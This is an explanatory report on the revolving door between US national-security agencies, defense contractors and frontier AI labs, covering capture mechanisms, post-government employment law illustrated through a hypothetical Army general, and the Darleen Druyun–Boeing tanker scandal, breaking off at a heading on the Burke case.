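# Revolving doors between national-security agencies, frontier AI labs and defense contractors

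## What the revolving door is and how it could bend a decision

The revolving door is the movement of people between government posts and the companies that those posts regulate, fund or buy from. *Leave the Door Open?* (Eckstein, Granov and Shillo, 2026) calls a move from business into government the "entrance" route and a move out of government the "exit" route. The same person may take both more than once. The study found that 495 of the 6,430 directors and executive officers in the S&P 500, an index of large listed American companies, had worked in government, or about one in thirteen. More of them had served in the armed forces than in any other institution. Only 128 of the 495 had gone into the sector they had dealt with as officials. The count leaves out lobbyists, consultants and ordinary employees, so it understates the total movement between government and business.

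In national security, the revolving door moves people among three groups: government agencies, defense contractors and frontier AI labs. The agencies that buy and oversee are the intelligence services and the US defense department (the Pentagon, also called the Department of War since September 2025). Their officials decide what to buy and on what terms, and judge whether it works. Defense contractors such as Lockheed Martin, Raytheon and Boeing sell to them. US efforts to track officials who join these contractors date back to 1969, according to *Post-Government Employment Restrictions* (2021), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The frontier AI labs, the newest group, are the companies that train the most capable general AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI.

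The labs became defense suppliers quickly. On July 14, 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million (CDAO, 2025). The ceiling is the most the Pentagon may spend under an award, and actual spending can be far lower. The news site The Intercept sued to obtain more than 400 pages of contract papers. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) draws on those papers and reports that the companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from warfighting to logistics and intelligence. Those prototypes became the basis of the AI tools now on the Pentagon's classified networks.

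At first, Anthropic's models were the only ones of the four used in classified work, through a partnership with the contractor Palantir. Anthropic later clashed with the Pentagon because it wanted terms against using its models for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on "all lawful purposes". The Pentagon labeled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. By May 2026, eight other companies had agreed to put their AI on classified networks (DefenseScoop, *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*, 2026). In September, the Pentagon's research chief, Emil Michael, said about 90 percent of classified systems had already moved off Anthropic (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). A few officials can now let a lab into the classified market or keep it out, which is why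 their past and future employers matter.

### Five routes from a job to a decision

None of the people in the examples below exists.

The crudest route is to trade a favor for a job. For example, a program manager tells a drone maker that she will score its bid well if the company has a job for her next year. The company agrees, and she raises the score.

*A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023) uses a mathematical model of a firm that deals with regulators over time, and finds that the firm may do better with jobs than with bribes because everyone can see a job. When a lenient official gets a well-paid post, other officials learn that the firm rewards leniency and can be relied on to do it again, which they could not learn from a secret payment. A job also looks more respectable than a bribe.

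But an official may also act only on the hope of a job. For example, an Army officer who tests AI models may be two years from retirement and want to work for one of the labs whose models he tests. Nobody there has mentioned a job to him, yet he describes that lab's failures as minor and its rivals' as serious. Transparency International UK's *Managing Revolving Door Risks in Westminster* (2023) uses the phrase "going soft" for officials who treat an industry gently to signal their sympathies. Investigators would find no job offer or messages about one, and the officer may not admit the motive to himself.

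People who come into government from a company can still have an interest in its success, because they own shares or feel loyal to it. For example, a lab's former vice president might take a senior Pentagon post, keep her stock options, and then recommend a way of buying computing power that only two companies can supply, one of them the lab. Even without the options, she might be influenced by gratitude, friendships or a wish to see her old project succeed. One federal ethics rule touches on gratitude. The Congressional Research Service's *Entering the Executive Branch of Government* explains that an official may have to stay out of certain matters involving a former employer if that employer made an "extraordinary payment" before the official took office. An unusually large parting bonus is the obvious example.

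Officials who leave government for industry take contacts and inside knowledge with them. For example, a retired general might join a contractor and telephone a colonel he once promoted, who now runs the competition for a battlefield data system. He might also remember, from budget meetings he attended while serving, how much the Army is ready to pay. The colonel could favor him without being corrupt, since Transparency International UK points out that serving officials may oblige an old colleague out of respect or a wish to please, sometimes without noticing. As for inside knowledge like the budget figure, British law punishes insider dealing and breaches of official secrecy, but the organization describes a grey area between those crimes and a harmless memoir, where companies hire people for what they know of recent and coming policy.

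The last route requires no self-interest. An official who spent ten years at AI labs might own no shares in them and not want to go back. But when a lab and an outside tester disagree over whether a model is safe to deploy, he may still find the lab's engineers more convincing because they reason the way he does. Scholars call this cultural capture. Eckstein and colleagues take the idea from the legal scholar James Kwak, who named three mechanisms behind it: officials lean toward people they see as their own kind (identity), people they look up to (status) and people they know (relationships). A career in the industry creates all three, though years of friendly meetings could have much the same effect on an official who never worked in it.

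When OpenAI hired the former Army secretary Dan Driscoll in November 2026, Gwanhoo Lee of American University described the hire as part of a trend. Lee told Rogelberg (2026), in *OpenAI's hire of former Pentagon official Dan Driscoll is part of 'trend'*, that the company hires significant officials to strengthen its relationship and business with the government. Such hires can also give a security agency influence over a company. For example, a former intelligence officer on a lab's security committee might persuade her colleagues to keep quiet about a software flaw that her old agency is exploiting. She might do so out of conviction, without instructions from anyone.

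The public record partly shows what a security agency might want from a lab. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reported that the military sought a tool with "minimal refusal rates", meaning a model that seldom declines a request. The Pentagon sought this through a contract and didn't need an ally inside the company. But a former official's advice in a meeting would be harder to uncover, because it usually doesn't leave documents that a lawsuit can bring to light, as a contract does.

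### The case for letting people move

Few people know how a frontier model behaves, where it fails and what it costs to run, and most of them learned it at a handful of companies. An agency that refused to hire from those companies would have to rely on people who had never built such a model to judge their products. GAO acknowledges that both sides benefit when contractors hire former officials, because the company gains their knowledge and skills and the Pentagon can deal with people who understand what it is asking for. Transparency International UK also says that movement between business and government spreads useful knowledge, citing Britain's Vaccine Taskforce, which brought officials together with private supply-chain specialists during the pandemic.

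The prospect of a job in industry could also make officials stricter. If companies hire former officials for their ability, a regulator who wants a good job later has reason to show ability now, which may mean asking hard questions, inspecting thoroughly and winning cases. Zheng's *The Revolving Door* sets out this "human-capital" theory in response to studies that found either no clear sign of capture (when an agency regularly favors the companies it should oversee) or tougher enforcement by officials who hoped to move to industry. Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang also found that American regulators who move between the public and private sectors enforce rules more strictly than those who don't.

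It is less clear how far this applies to defense, because most of the research concerns regulators, and the people who choose AI models for the Pentagon are mainly buyers. A lab might well admire a candidate who had bargained down prices and rejected products that failed tests, or it might prefer one who had signed the contract. Zheng's "market-expansion" theory adds a further complication, since it holds that officials may increase demand for the services they will later sell. A regulator could do this by writing more rules, which create work for people who understand them. The equivalent for a Pentagon technologist would be to expand AI programs in general, which would not show up as favoritism because it favors no single company.

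This counts against banning later jobs outright, though the bargain and the whispered budget figure are still harmful. In De Chiara and Schwarz's model, a rule that allows or forbids a later job at the firm based on what the official reported about it is usually more efficient than a blanket ban.

### Recusal, divestiture and waiver

Governments mostly try to remove officials' conflicts of interest without losing the officials. In the United States, a criminal statute bars officials from taking part "personally and substantially" in matters in which they have a financial interest. *Analyzing Potential Conflicts of Interest*, from the federal Office of Government Ethics (OGE), adds that the interests of a spouse or minor child count as the official's own. Officials with such an interest can resolve the conflict in a few ways.

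Recusal means that the official stays out of the decision and leaves it to someone else. This causes little disruption if the conflict involves only a minor part of the job. But a person hired to choose the Pentagon's AI suppliers cannot withdraw from every choice that involves AI, so recusal makes no sense for conflicts that involve the official's main duties.

Divestiture means selling the holding. Federal law imposes no general duty to sell, but an agency's ethics officers can require it. An official who sells to comply with ethics rules can postpone the capital gains tax by first getting a certificate from the ethics office and then putting the proceeds into permitted investments.

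A waiver is written permission to take part despite the interest. Agencies generally consider one only when neither recusal nor divestiture is reasonable, according to the ethics office's guide *Resolving Conflicts of Interest*. A blind trust, in which an independent trustee manages the official's money, does not resolve the conflict immediately, because the official still knows which shares went in. Each of those holdings remains a conflict until the trustee has sold it or reduced it to less than $1,000.

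These tools depend on somebody noticing the conflict. The Congressional Research Service's *Financial Disclosure* (2023) describes the routine. Officials in covered posts list their assets, debts and employment agreements, and an ethics officer in their agency reads the form and negotiates a remedy if one is needed. This works very well for shares. It can also catch a job offer, because an official who is negotiating with a company must stay out of matters that affect it. But it can't detect a hope that the official has never voiced, and selling assets can't remove an official's outlook.

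### Telling bias from expertise

If an official picks a lab's model in March and joins the lab in September, the timing is consistent with a bargain. It is also consistent with an official who hoped for a job, who shared the lab's outlook, or who correctly judged the model the best on offer and went to work for people she admired. Research on stock analysts by Ben Lourie, summarized in the business school magazine Chicago Booth Review, ran into the same difficulty. In the year before they left for industry, analysts gave their future employers more favorable forecasts and downgraded those employers' competitors. Lourie regards the pattern as capture but does not call it an exchange of favors. A company knows what candidates have written about it and may simply hire the ones who like it.

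*The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (Shive and Forster, 2017) found that financial firms' shares rose by an average of 0.6 percent, relative to their industry, on the day the firms announced the hire of a former regulator. Such a gain is weak evidence of favoritism, because investors would be as pleased with a hire who understood the rules as with one who brought favors.

Comparisons provide better evidence. If colleagues with nothing at stake scored the same bids, comparing their ranking with the official's shows whether she departed from it and whether every departure helped the same company. If her opinion of a lab improved in the month that job talks began, with no new test results to explain it, expertise is an unlikely reason. The outcome of the purchase is also evidence, because expertise should lead to working equipment at a fair price more often than favoritism does. Proving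 that she and the company struck a bargain requires more direct evidence, such as messages, a record of the job talks or a confession.

*The Law and Economics of Lawyers* tests the value of contacts by following former judges in China who left the bench to practice law. In otherwise identical lawsuits, they won 8 to 23 percent more often for their clients than other lawyers did. The study then compares their results in their home courts with their results elsewhere. Legal skill should help a former judge in any court, while old friendships help mostly at home, so an advantage elsewhere suggests "know how" and an extra advantage at home suggests "know who". The study found both. The same reasoning would apply to a former Army official at an AI lab. If the lab does as well with the Navy, where he knows few people, as it does with the Army, he has probably brought knowledge more than access.

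A shared outlook is the hardest of the five to test. The best available sign would be officials who have worked in industry answering the same question differently from those who haven't, when neither group has money at stake. Even then, the officials from industry might be right.

Any such comparison has to account for closeness that doesn't come from hiring, since an agency may favor a lab because the two have spent a year building something together. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who read the contract papers for The Intercept, told Biddle that engineers were working "in lockstep" with the military on the systems. A lab that employs a former general should therefore be compared with a lab that has the same kind of contract but doesn't employ one.

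## American cooling-off rules, applied to one departing official

In this hypothetical example, Anna Cole is an Army lieutenant general who has managed the Army's program for buying frontier AI models for three years. Lab A won the program's $60 million contract, and Lab B bid and lost. Cole now wants to retire and work for a lab, preferably Lab A.

American law leaves her free to work in the industry. It mostly restricts the decisions she can take part in while she looks for a job and the people she can contact once she has one. Only one of the main rules would keep her off a company's payroll. Levine, Barna and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of Certain Ethics Requirements on DOD Hiring, Retention, and Operations*, explain why Congress has stopped short of a general ban. The Pentagon commissioned the study on Congress's orders from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that runs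 research centers for the government. The researchers accept that the hope of a job, old friendships and inside information are reasons to restrict former officials. But the government also has to recruit people and hear from those who know its problems, and former officials have to earn a living, especially military officers, because the law limits how long they can serve.

### While she is still in uniform

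A criminal statute, 18 U.S.C. 208, bars officials from taking part in matters in which they or a prospective employer have a financial interest. If Cole is negotiating a job with Lab A, she commits a crime by helping to decide whether its model passed a test that the contract requires.

Ethics regulations apply even before negotiations start. Suppose a recruiter from Lab A writes to her in March and she answers that she would rather talk in the summer. She counts as seeking employment because she has only postponed the conversation, even though they haven't discussed a post or a salary, and she must stay out of matters that affect Lab A. If the lab is bidding for a contract she is helping to award, the Procurement Integrity Act also requires her to report the contact in writing. Once negotiations begin, the STOCK Act, a 2012 law on officials' financial conduct, gives her three business days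 to notify her ethics office.

Recusal would be awkward for Cole, since Lab A is her program's main supplier. Her simplest course is to hand over the program before she talks to anyone about a job. None of these duties arises while she only hopes for an offer. Levine and colleagues point out that almost any company could be an official's future employer, so a rule against deciding anything that affects a possible employer could stop the government from making some decisions at all.

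Cole also needs a written ethics opinion. Section 847 of the fiscal 2008 defense act requires senior officials who worked on large purchases to request one before taking pay from any defense contractor in their first two years out of office. The contractor can't pay them until it has checked that they received the opinion. The rule covers all of the Pentagon's more than 30,000 contractors, including those the official never dealt with. The opinion explains which restrictions apply, so neither Cole nor Lab A could later claim not to have known about them.

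### After she retires

A cooling-off period is a fixed time after leaving office during which the law forbids certain jobs or contacts. Most American cooling-off periods impose a representational ban, which lets a former official take a job but not contact the government to influence it on someone else's behalf. A compensation ban goes further and forbids the former official from accepting pay from a particular company.

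| Rule | Trigger | What it forbids | Duration | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 U.S.C. 208 | Negotiating for a job, or having an arrangement for one | Taking a substantial part in matters that affect the prospective employer | While in office | Up to one year in prison, or five if willful; fines or civil penalties |
| STOCK Act notice | Start of job negotiations | Negotiating without telling the ethics office | Notice due within three business days | Discipline by the agency |
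| 18 U.S.C. 207(a)(1) | Personal and substantial work on a matter involving specific parties | Representing others to the government on that matter | Life of the matter | Same as section 208 |
| 18 U.S.C. 207(a)(2) | Official responsibility for such a matter in the last year of service | Representing others to the government on that matter | Two years | Same as section 208 |
| 18 U.S.C. 207(c) | Senior rank, including all generals and admirals | Representing others to the official's former agency or component on any matter | One year | Same as section 208 |
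| Section 1045, fiscal 2018 defense act | Rank of general or admiral, or the civilian equivalent | Lobbying certain senior officials about Pentagon business | Two years for three and four stars, one year for one and two | None in the section |
| Procurement Integrity Act | A listed role or decision on a contract above $10 million | Taking pay from the contractor | One year | For the official, up to $50,000 plus twice the pay; for the company, up to $500,000 plus twice the pay (before inflation adjustments) |

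The first two bans after retirement apply only to matters involving specific parties, such as a contract, claim or investigation with named outside parties. Cole worked on Lab A's contract herself, so she can never argue Lab A's side of it to the government, even if the contract runs for ten years. If one of her subordinates handled a billing dispute with another supplier, she can't represent that supplier in the dispute for two years, even if she never saw the file, because it was still her responsibility.

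The one-year ban in section 207(c) bars Cole from contacting anyone in the Army on Lab A's behalf to influence an official decision, regardless of what she worked on and even if the product didn't exist when she served. It also covers temporary officials who served at least 60 days in their last year. The statute exempts some conversations, including purely scientific or technological briefings under procedures that the agency accepts. Cole could therefore explain how a model works if she followed those procedures and did not turn the briefing into a sales pitch.

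The Procurement Integrity Act could keep Cole from taking the job she wants most. The roles it covers include the contracting officer, the official who chooses the winning bid, the leaders of the evaluation teams, and the program manager and deputy. Cole was the program manager, so she can't take pay from Lab A for a year. The year starts when she leaves that role, so an officer who spends her last twelve months in another post can join the supplier as soon as she retires. The act also lets her work for a division or affiliate of the company that doesn't make similar products, though a lab with one main product may not have any.

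A general two levels above Cole might have had more influence over the program without being on the list. He could start at Lab A the day after he left, unless he had personally made one of the decisions the act names, such as awarding the contract or approving a payment above $10 million.

The Procurement Integrity Act covers the Pentagon's $200 million award to OpenAI in 2025. The award was an "other transaction", a flexible agreement for prototypes that is exempt from many procurement rules, but 10 U.S.C. 4022 treats such agreements as procurements for the purposes of the Act.

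Criminal cases are rare. Levine and colleagues counted 113 federal employees in the government's annual surveys of conflict-of-interest prosecutions, 39 of them from the Pentagon. That is about the Pentagon's share of the federal civilian workforce, and well below its share if active-duty troops are included. They also cite GAO's finding of only a handful of reported violations by former Pentagon staff over a decade. These low figures could reflect good compliance, or improper calls by former officials that nobody reported.

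### Whom she can call

Ethics rules divide the Pentagon into separate components, including the Army, the Navy, the Air Force and several of the intelligence agencies. For most senior officials, the one-year ban covers only the component where they served. Cole spent her career in the Army, so section 207(c) lets her call the Navy on her first day at a lab. For Senate-confirmed officials on the government's top pay scale, such as former Army secretary Dan Driscoll, the one-year ban covers the whole department. Former cabinet members, including defense secretaries, face a two-year ban that also covers contact with Senate-confirmed officials elsewhere in the executive branch.

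Section 1045 closes part of the gap because it covers every component, but it restricts only contacts with certain officials, mainly generals, admirals and political appointees. The table shows whether the two rules together would allow Cole to try to win her employer a new contract unrelated to her old program.

| Person she wants to persuade | 3 months after retiring | 18 months after | 30 months after |
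|---|---|---|---|
| An Army major | No, under section 207(c) | Yes | Yes |
| A Navy captain | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A Navy admiral | No, under section 1045 | No, under section 1045 | Yes |
| A political appointee in the defense secretary's office | No, under section 1045 | No, under section 1045 | Yes |

The Navy captain may be the most useful of the four, because officers of that rank often run programs and advise the people who choose suppliers. But Cole probably doesn't know him. The rules are strictest for Army generals, her closest colleagues. Both rules cover them in the first year, and only section 1045 covers them in the second.

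### What she can do on the first day

Lab B lost the competition, so the compensation ban doesn't apply to it, and Cole can start there the day after she retires. She can manage engineers, explain what soldiers need from a model and help plan the company's next bid. She can do most of this for Lab A too, after the one-year ban ends.

Section 207 even lets her advise on the contract she used to run, provided she does not communicate with her old agency. Levine and colleagues quote an example from the federal ethics regulations in which an official who administered a research contract goes to work for the company that holds it. A vice president asks her for a paper on whom to approach at her old agency, and what to tell them, to win more funding and settle a dispute over a clause. Under the regulations, she may write it. In another example, a former official writes a report for a client to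 submit to her old agency. The report carries only her firm's name, but it counts as a communication from her because she expects the agency to know who wrote it.

Cole can therefore tell Lab A's sales team which colonel worries about false alarms and which one worries about cost, but the team can't tell either colonel that the advice came from her. The rule stops her from using her name to influence officials, but the company can still use nearly everything she learned.

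Work on general policy restricts her even less. Suppose she helped write a safety standard that every model on Army networks must meet. The lifetime ban doesn't cover the standard, because it applies to all suppliers and names none. After her cooling-off periods end, she can ask the Army to relax the standard on Lab A's behalf. The ban also doesn't cover work she did before a purchase had any bidders. If she approved a study of whether AI models could help plan missile defenses, and the Army later invited bids for such a system, she could represent a bidder, because no company was a party when she did her work. The ban could apply if the Army had already singled out one lab as the likely supplier.

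These early decisions can be worth more to a company than the award. For example, a requirement that a model run on a certain kind of chip may determine which lab can win. Yet the lifetime ban may cover an official who only processed the winner's paperwork but not one who set requirements with a future employer in mind.

Separate rules cover inside information. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for Cole to disclose Lab B's confidential costs, and the Procurement Integrity Act forbids her to reveal bids or the Army's rankings of them. She also remains barred from disclosing classified information. Levine and colleagues, however, identify a possible gap for internal plans, such as budget information, that fall into none of these categories. A regulation forbids serving officials to use any non-public information for private gain, but no equally broad rule covers former officials. Cole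 might therefore be free to tell her new employer how much the Army hopes to spend on AI in two years' time.

### Working for a foreign government

The rules on working for foreign employers are stricter. For a year after leaving, a senior official such as Cole can't represent, aid or advise a foreign government that is trying to influence American officials, even behind the scenes. As a retired regular officer, she would also need the U.S. government's permission before taking a job with a foreign state.

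The strictest limits apply to former intelligence officers. Congress tightened them in 2022, after three former American intelligence and military operatives admitted providing hacking services to the United Arab Emirates. Under 50 U.S.C. 3073a, people who held a post their intelligence agency identified as sensitive can't work for a foreign government, or advise it on intelligence, military or internal security matters, for 30 months after leaving that post. The ban is permanent for a short list of countries that includes China and Russia. A willful violation can bring up to five years in prison.

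Unlike the domestic rules, the statute bars the employment itself. It also covers companies that a foreign government controls or largely finances. A former National Security Agency officer could therefore join an American lab in which a Gulf state's fund holds a small stake, but probably not an AI company that the same state owns.

### The fight over section 1045

Section 1045 takes many of its terms from a series of presidential ethics pledges. In 1993, Bill Clinton required senior appointees to promise not to lobby their old agencies for five years. Barack Obama's pledge banned senior appointees from lobbying the executive branch as registered lobbyists for the rest of his administration. In January 2017, Donald Trump widened the ban to "lobbying activities", a phrase from the Lobbying Disclosure Act that also covers research and planning for other people's lobbying. Senator John McCain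 then wrote section 1045. As a presidential candidate in 2008, he had promised a lifetime lobbying ban for members of his administration.

Trump revoked his own ethics pledge on his last day in office in 2021, and Joe Biden issued another. Trump revoked Biden's on January 20, 2025, in an order that did not replace it. These changes would not have affected Cole, because the recent pledges applied to civilian political appointees and not to career officers. Section 1045 is a statute and remained in force.

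Levine and colleagues regard section 1045 as the worst of the four Pentagon ethics provisions they reviewed. It borrows its definitions from the Lobbying Disclosure Act, which was meant to make lobbyists register and report their spending, so the definitions are a poor guide to which telephone calls are illegal. To apply them, Cole has to work out whether the person she is calling holds a covered post, whether the subject falls into one of four categories, and whether one of nineteen exceptions applies. Many departing officers stop listening when they hear the word "lobbying", because they don't intend to become lobbyists. One Pentagon ethics official estimated that 95 percent of their dealings with former officials were follow-up questions about what the section means.

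The study's main objection is to the ban on behind-the-scenes help. A colonel can't do a favor for an old friend if he doesn't know that the friend is involved, so the ban does little to prevent the abuse of connections. The Pentagon has also interpreted the ban as applying only to lobbying aimed at other agencies. Cole can therefore help Lab A prepare a pitch to the Pentagon, where she has connections, but not one to the Energy Department about a Pentagon program, even if she has never met anyone there.

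The evidence that section 1045 and similar rules hurt recruitment is weaker. Former officials who had tried to hire engineers, software specialists and supply-chain experts told the researchers that candidates balked at the restrictions. One said of younger candidates with families and mortgages that "the straight answers scare them". But this evidence was all second-hand, since no interviewee had turned down a Pentagon job because of the rules. All of them also named other deterrents, including low pay, and the researchers found no data that could measure the rules' effect. The Institute for Defense Analyses' *Effects of Ethics Regulations for Post-Government Employment* (2024), a short summary of the study, describes the anecdotal evidence as "relatively strong" without mentioning that it is second-hand.

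The researchers used Pentagon personnel records to check whether senior people stayed for longer or shorter periods after the rules tightened, and found no consistent effect. A few interviewees believed that some two-star generals retire early to avoid the two-year ban that comes with a third star. The records couldn't rule this out. When one general declines a promotion, another takes it, so the number of three-star generals stays the same even if the Pentagon is losing its better candidates.

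The researchers interviewed 38 current or former officers and civilian officials, along with 12 ethics officials and some outsiders. Many of them had a personal stake in looser rules. One former official said the two-year limit had "completely torpedoed" his employment prospects. That is good evidence that the rule costs people money, but much weaker evidence about whether it harms the public.

People who want longer bans worry about the relationships officials keep after they leave. Senator Elizabeth Warren argues that a contractor's employee who used to sit near a Pentagon buyer is more likely to get a call returned, a meeting and a sale. The Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, says the revolving door leads officials to confuse contractors' financial interests with military effectiveness. A representative of a public-interest group told the researchers that one year "was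 never long enough to get rid of those connections". This argument is most convincing for career officers like Cole, who may be calling people they have known for thirty years. Some of those officers agree, including a retired four-star officer who said, "I didn't blink when they went from one year to two years."

Levine and colleagues could not call the two-year period for the most senior officials unreasonable, and they accept that a longer period probably reduces the opportunities for improper influence. But they doubt that section 1045 adds much protection to Pentagon contracts, because competition rules, higher-level reviews and protests by losing bidders already guard against favoritism. Lab B, for instance, has a strong incentive to complain if Cole's old colleagues favor her new employer.

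That argument is weaker for frontier AI than for trucks or ships. GAO generally doesn't hear protests against the award of prototype agreements like OpenAI's, so a losing lab has fewer ways to challenge the choice. Enforcement is also a problem. The law firm Wiley noted in *Strict New DOD Revolving Door Prohibitions Effective Now* that section 1045 contains no sanctions, and that it was unclear whether the Pentagon could respond to a violation by suspending the contractor employing the offender or excluding it from future contracts.

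Congress could fix much of this without shortening anyone's cooling-off period. One option that Levine and colleagues describe would rewrite section 1045 in the familiar terms of section 207 and drop the ban on behind-the-scenes help. Cole would still have to wait two years before lobbying a general, but she could more easily tell whom she was allowed to contact.

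## Darleen Druyun, Robert Burke and jobs traded for contracts

Darleen Druyun went to prison over 18 U.S.C. 208, the law that would make Anna Cole step aside while she looked for work. Druyun was the Air Force's principal deputy assistant secretary for acquisition and management from 1993 until November 2002, and oversaw its purchasing. In her last months there, she discussed a job with Boeing while negotiating with the company over one of the Air Force's largest deals. Two decades later, a jury convicted Admiral Robert Burke of bribery for steering a far smaller contract to a company that later hired him.

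### How Boeing recruited Druyun

In 2000 Druyun had asked Michael Sears, who became Boeing's chief financial officer that year, to find work for her daughter's boyfriend (later her son-in-law) and then for her daughter. Boeing hired both that autumn, and GAO later found that the company had created the daughter's position.

By 2002 Druyun was overseeing talks on a roughly $20 billion lease of 100 Boeing 767s converted into tankers to refuel other aircraft in flight. When Sears pleaded guilty, the U.S. Department of Justice (2004) released a statement of facts that describes the job talks almost day by day, because Druyun's daughter, who worked at Boeing, had conducted much of them by e-mail.

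On August 13, 2002, Druyun told Sears that she was thinking of retiring. He said he would like to discuss a job at the right time, and she answered that she first had to finish some Air Force work involving Boeing. Her answer, like Cole's reply to the recruiter, already counted as seeking employment, so she should have withdrawn from Boeing's business that day. She knew the procedure, since two weeks later she formally withdrew from all matters involving Lockheed Martin, Boeing's main rival, which was also interviewing her.

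On September 3 the daughter sent Sears an encrypted e-mail with a subject line asking him not to forward it. She told him that her mother was talking to Lockheed and urged him to recruit her mother. "We need to be on her menu!" Sears replied. The daughter explained that the tanker deal might be "too much of a conflict right now". Two days later she told him what her mother wanted, including a job like chief operating officer and seniority over a man her mother had outranked at the Pentagon. She added that her mother most admired Boeing for its "honest values".

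Boeing's top executives discussed hiring Druyun on October 7 and 8, while she was still negotiating the price of the company's tankers. They wanted her experience and wanted to keep her away from Lockheed. They chose a post as deputy head of the missile defense business because it was outside the Air Force's purchasing system, which would avoid conflicts of interest once she joined.

Druyun and Sears met alone on October 17, in a conference room at Orlando airport. She told him that she had shaken hands on a job with Lockheed the day before, and that they should not be discussing work at Boeing because she had not recused herself from Boeing matters. They still spent about half an hour discussing the post, the salary, a signing bonus and a starting date. Then they turned to the cost and late delivery of the F-22 fighter, on which Boeing was a subcontractor. The next day, Sears wrote to his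 colleagues about a "non-meeting" and recommended a salary of $250,000 with a $50,000 bonus. On October 22, Druyun attended a Pentagon meeting about a fair price for the tankers.

Later that month she turned Boeing down, partly because she had handled so much of its business. On November 5 she finally filed a letter withdrawing from Boeing matters, and Sears came to her Pentagon office the same day to offer much the same terms again. She retired on November 15, accepted the offer a month later and started in January 2003. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Boeing's package was more than double her Air Force pay.

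### What Boeing got

Druyun pleaded guilty in April 2004 to conspiring to violate section 208. She then failed a polygraph test and admitted that she had lied to investigators and fabricated diaries to support her story. Her new account was much more damaging to the Air Force. Jablonski's *Former Air Force official gets nine months in prison* summarized it for the Air Force's news agency, and Government Executive's *Path to Perdition* (2004) listed each deal.

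| Program | Year | Approximate value | What she admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanker lease | 2002 | $20 billion | Agreeing to a higher price than she thought right, as a "parting gift to Boeing", and giving Boeing a competitor's price data |
| NATO's AWACS radar aircraft | 2002 | $100 million | Settling a late contract on terms too generous to Boeing |
| New cockpit electronics for C-130 transports | 2001 | $4 billion | Choosing Boeing when it might not have been the best bidder |
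| Boeing's price claim on C-17 transports | 2000 | $412 million | Letting her relatives' employment influence the settlement |

Druyun's confession was incomplete. The Los Angeles Times' *Audit* reported in 2006 that the Pentagon's inspector general had found a fifth case, a $317 million contract for a weather-satellite sensor that Boeing won nine months after hiring Druyun's daughter. The auditors identified at least four instances in which Druyun had manipulated the ratings to help Boeing and hurt its competitor, Ball Aerospace.

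Even with a confession, the effect of the favoritism was hard to determine. When the losing bidders for the C-130 contract challenged the award, GAO upheld their protests but could not determine which of the four proposals should have won, partly because the contracting officer had told evaluators to destroy parts of their records. The Air Force decided in April 2005 to hold a new competition for most of the work, according to Defense Industry Daily's *$3.3B Rebid for C-130 Avionics*. In the summer of 2007, GAO was still telling the Air Force to reimburse the losers for their bidding costs, as Drake reported in *GAO Backs C-130 AMP Reimbursements* (2007).

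Boeing fired Druyun and Sears in November 2003. A judge sentenced Druyun to nine months in prison in October 2004, and Sears received four months the following year. In 2006 Boeing settled with the government for $615 million, including $565 million for civil claims, according to a company statement in Defense Industry Daily's *Boeing Reaches Settlement with US Government Over Druyun Scandal*. The $615 million also resolved a separate investigation into Boeing's possession of a rival's documents during a competition for rocket launches.

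The Pentagon stopped the tanker lease in December 2003 and later opened a new competition. According to Corruption Tracker's *The Boeing Tanker Case*, a team of Northrop Grumman and the European company EADS won, but Boeing had the result overturned because of flaws in the evaluation. Boeing won another round in 2011, so the Air Force eventually bought tankers from it.

### How the case came to light

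Reporters began asking questions in the summer of 2003, and Boeing hired outside lawyers to review how it had recruited Druyun. On July 4, three days before the lawyers interviewed her, she e-mailed Sears an account that left out their Orlando meeting and dated their first discussion of a job to November 5, after she had withdrawn from Boeing's business. Sears understood that she wanted him to support the story and replied, "Precisely as I can recall."

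The story lasted until October, by which time the Pentagon's inspector general had subpoenaed Boeing and the company had found e-mails about the hiring. When Boeing's lawyers interviewed Sears, he mentioned the Orlando meeting only after they showed him his calendar and the "non-meeting" e-mail. Senator John McCain's inquiry into the tanker lease also uncovered incriminating messages.

Druyun's colleagues had missed all this partly because her paperwork looked correct. She had withdrawn from matters involving Lockheed in August and from those involving Boeing in November. By her account, an Air Force lawyer reviewed the Boeing offer and concluded in writing, around December 5, that it fully complied with the rules. The evidence of the earlier talks was in Boeing's files, which he could not see. The opinions now required under section 847 have the same weakness, because the ethics lawyer still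 relies largely on what the official discloses.

Druyun's position also protected her, because she supervised the managers who were best placed to question her decisions. Anyone who disagreed with her about a technical rating could easily take it for an honest difference of judgment. Lockheed lost a competition for a small guided bomb and did not learn of her bias until October 2004, when her sentencing made the documents public. GAO accepted Lockheed's protest as timely because the company had no reason to know sooner. Levine and colleagues count such protests among the safeguards against favoritism, but in this case the protests resulted from the prosecution.

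The government was not checking how contractors handled these hires either. Seven large contractors, six of them among the Pentagon's ten biggest, told GAO for its report *Defense Ethics Program* (2005) that the Pentagon had not discussed or reviewed how they hired current and former officials. The two agencies that oversee contractors' operations and finances had not assessed their hiring. Pentagon regulations said that contractors should have ethics codes, training and ways of detecting misconduct, but did not require them to.

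One of the largest contractors, which GAO did not name, had commissioned an outside review of its hiring. The reviewers found that no single office managed the process, pre-hire records were inconsistent and nobody audited the results. The company relied heavily on employees to judge whether they were obeying the rules. That does not stop employees who intend to break a rule or honest ones who misread it. At Boeing, the head of human resources had put Druyun on the agenda of a senior executives' meeting five weeks before she left the Air Force. An outside check on hiring could have found that agenda item without relying on employees to report it.

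The Pentagon had more than 2,000 ethics counselors, but they could not tell GAO whether the people covered by the Procurement Integrity Act had received training in it. At the sites GAO visited, inspectors general had recorded at least 53 allegations of misconduct in five years. Ethics officials were supposed to track such cases but did not know about them. The Pentagon objected that tracking was a job for law enforcement. GAO did not try to estimate how many officials were breaking the rules, and unproved allegations from a dozen sites would be a poor basis for doing so.

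### Burke and Next Jump

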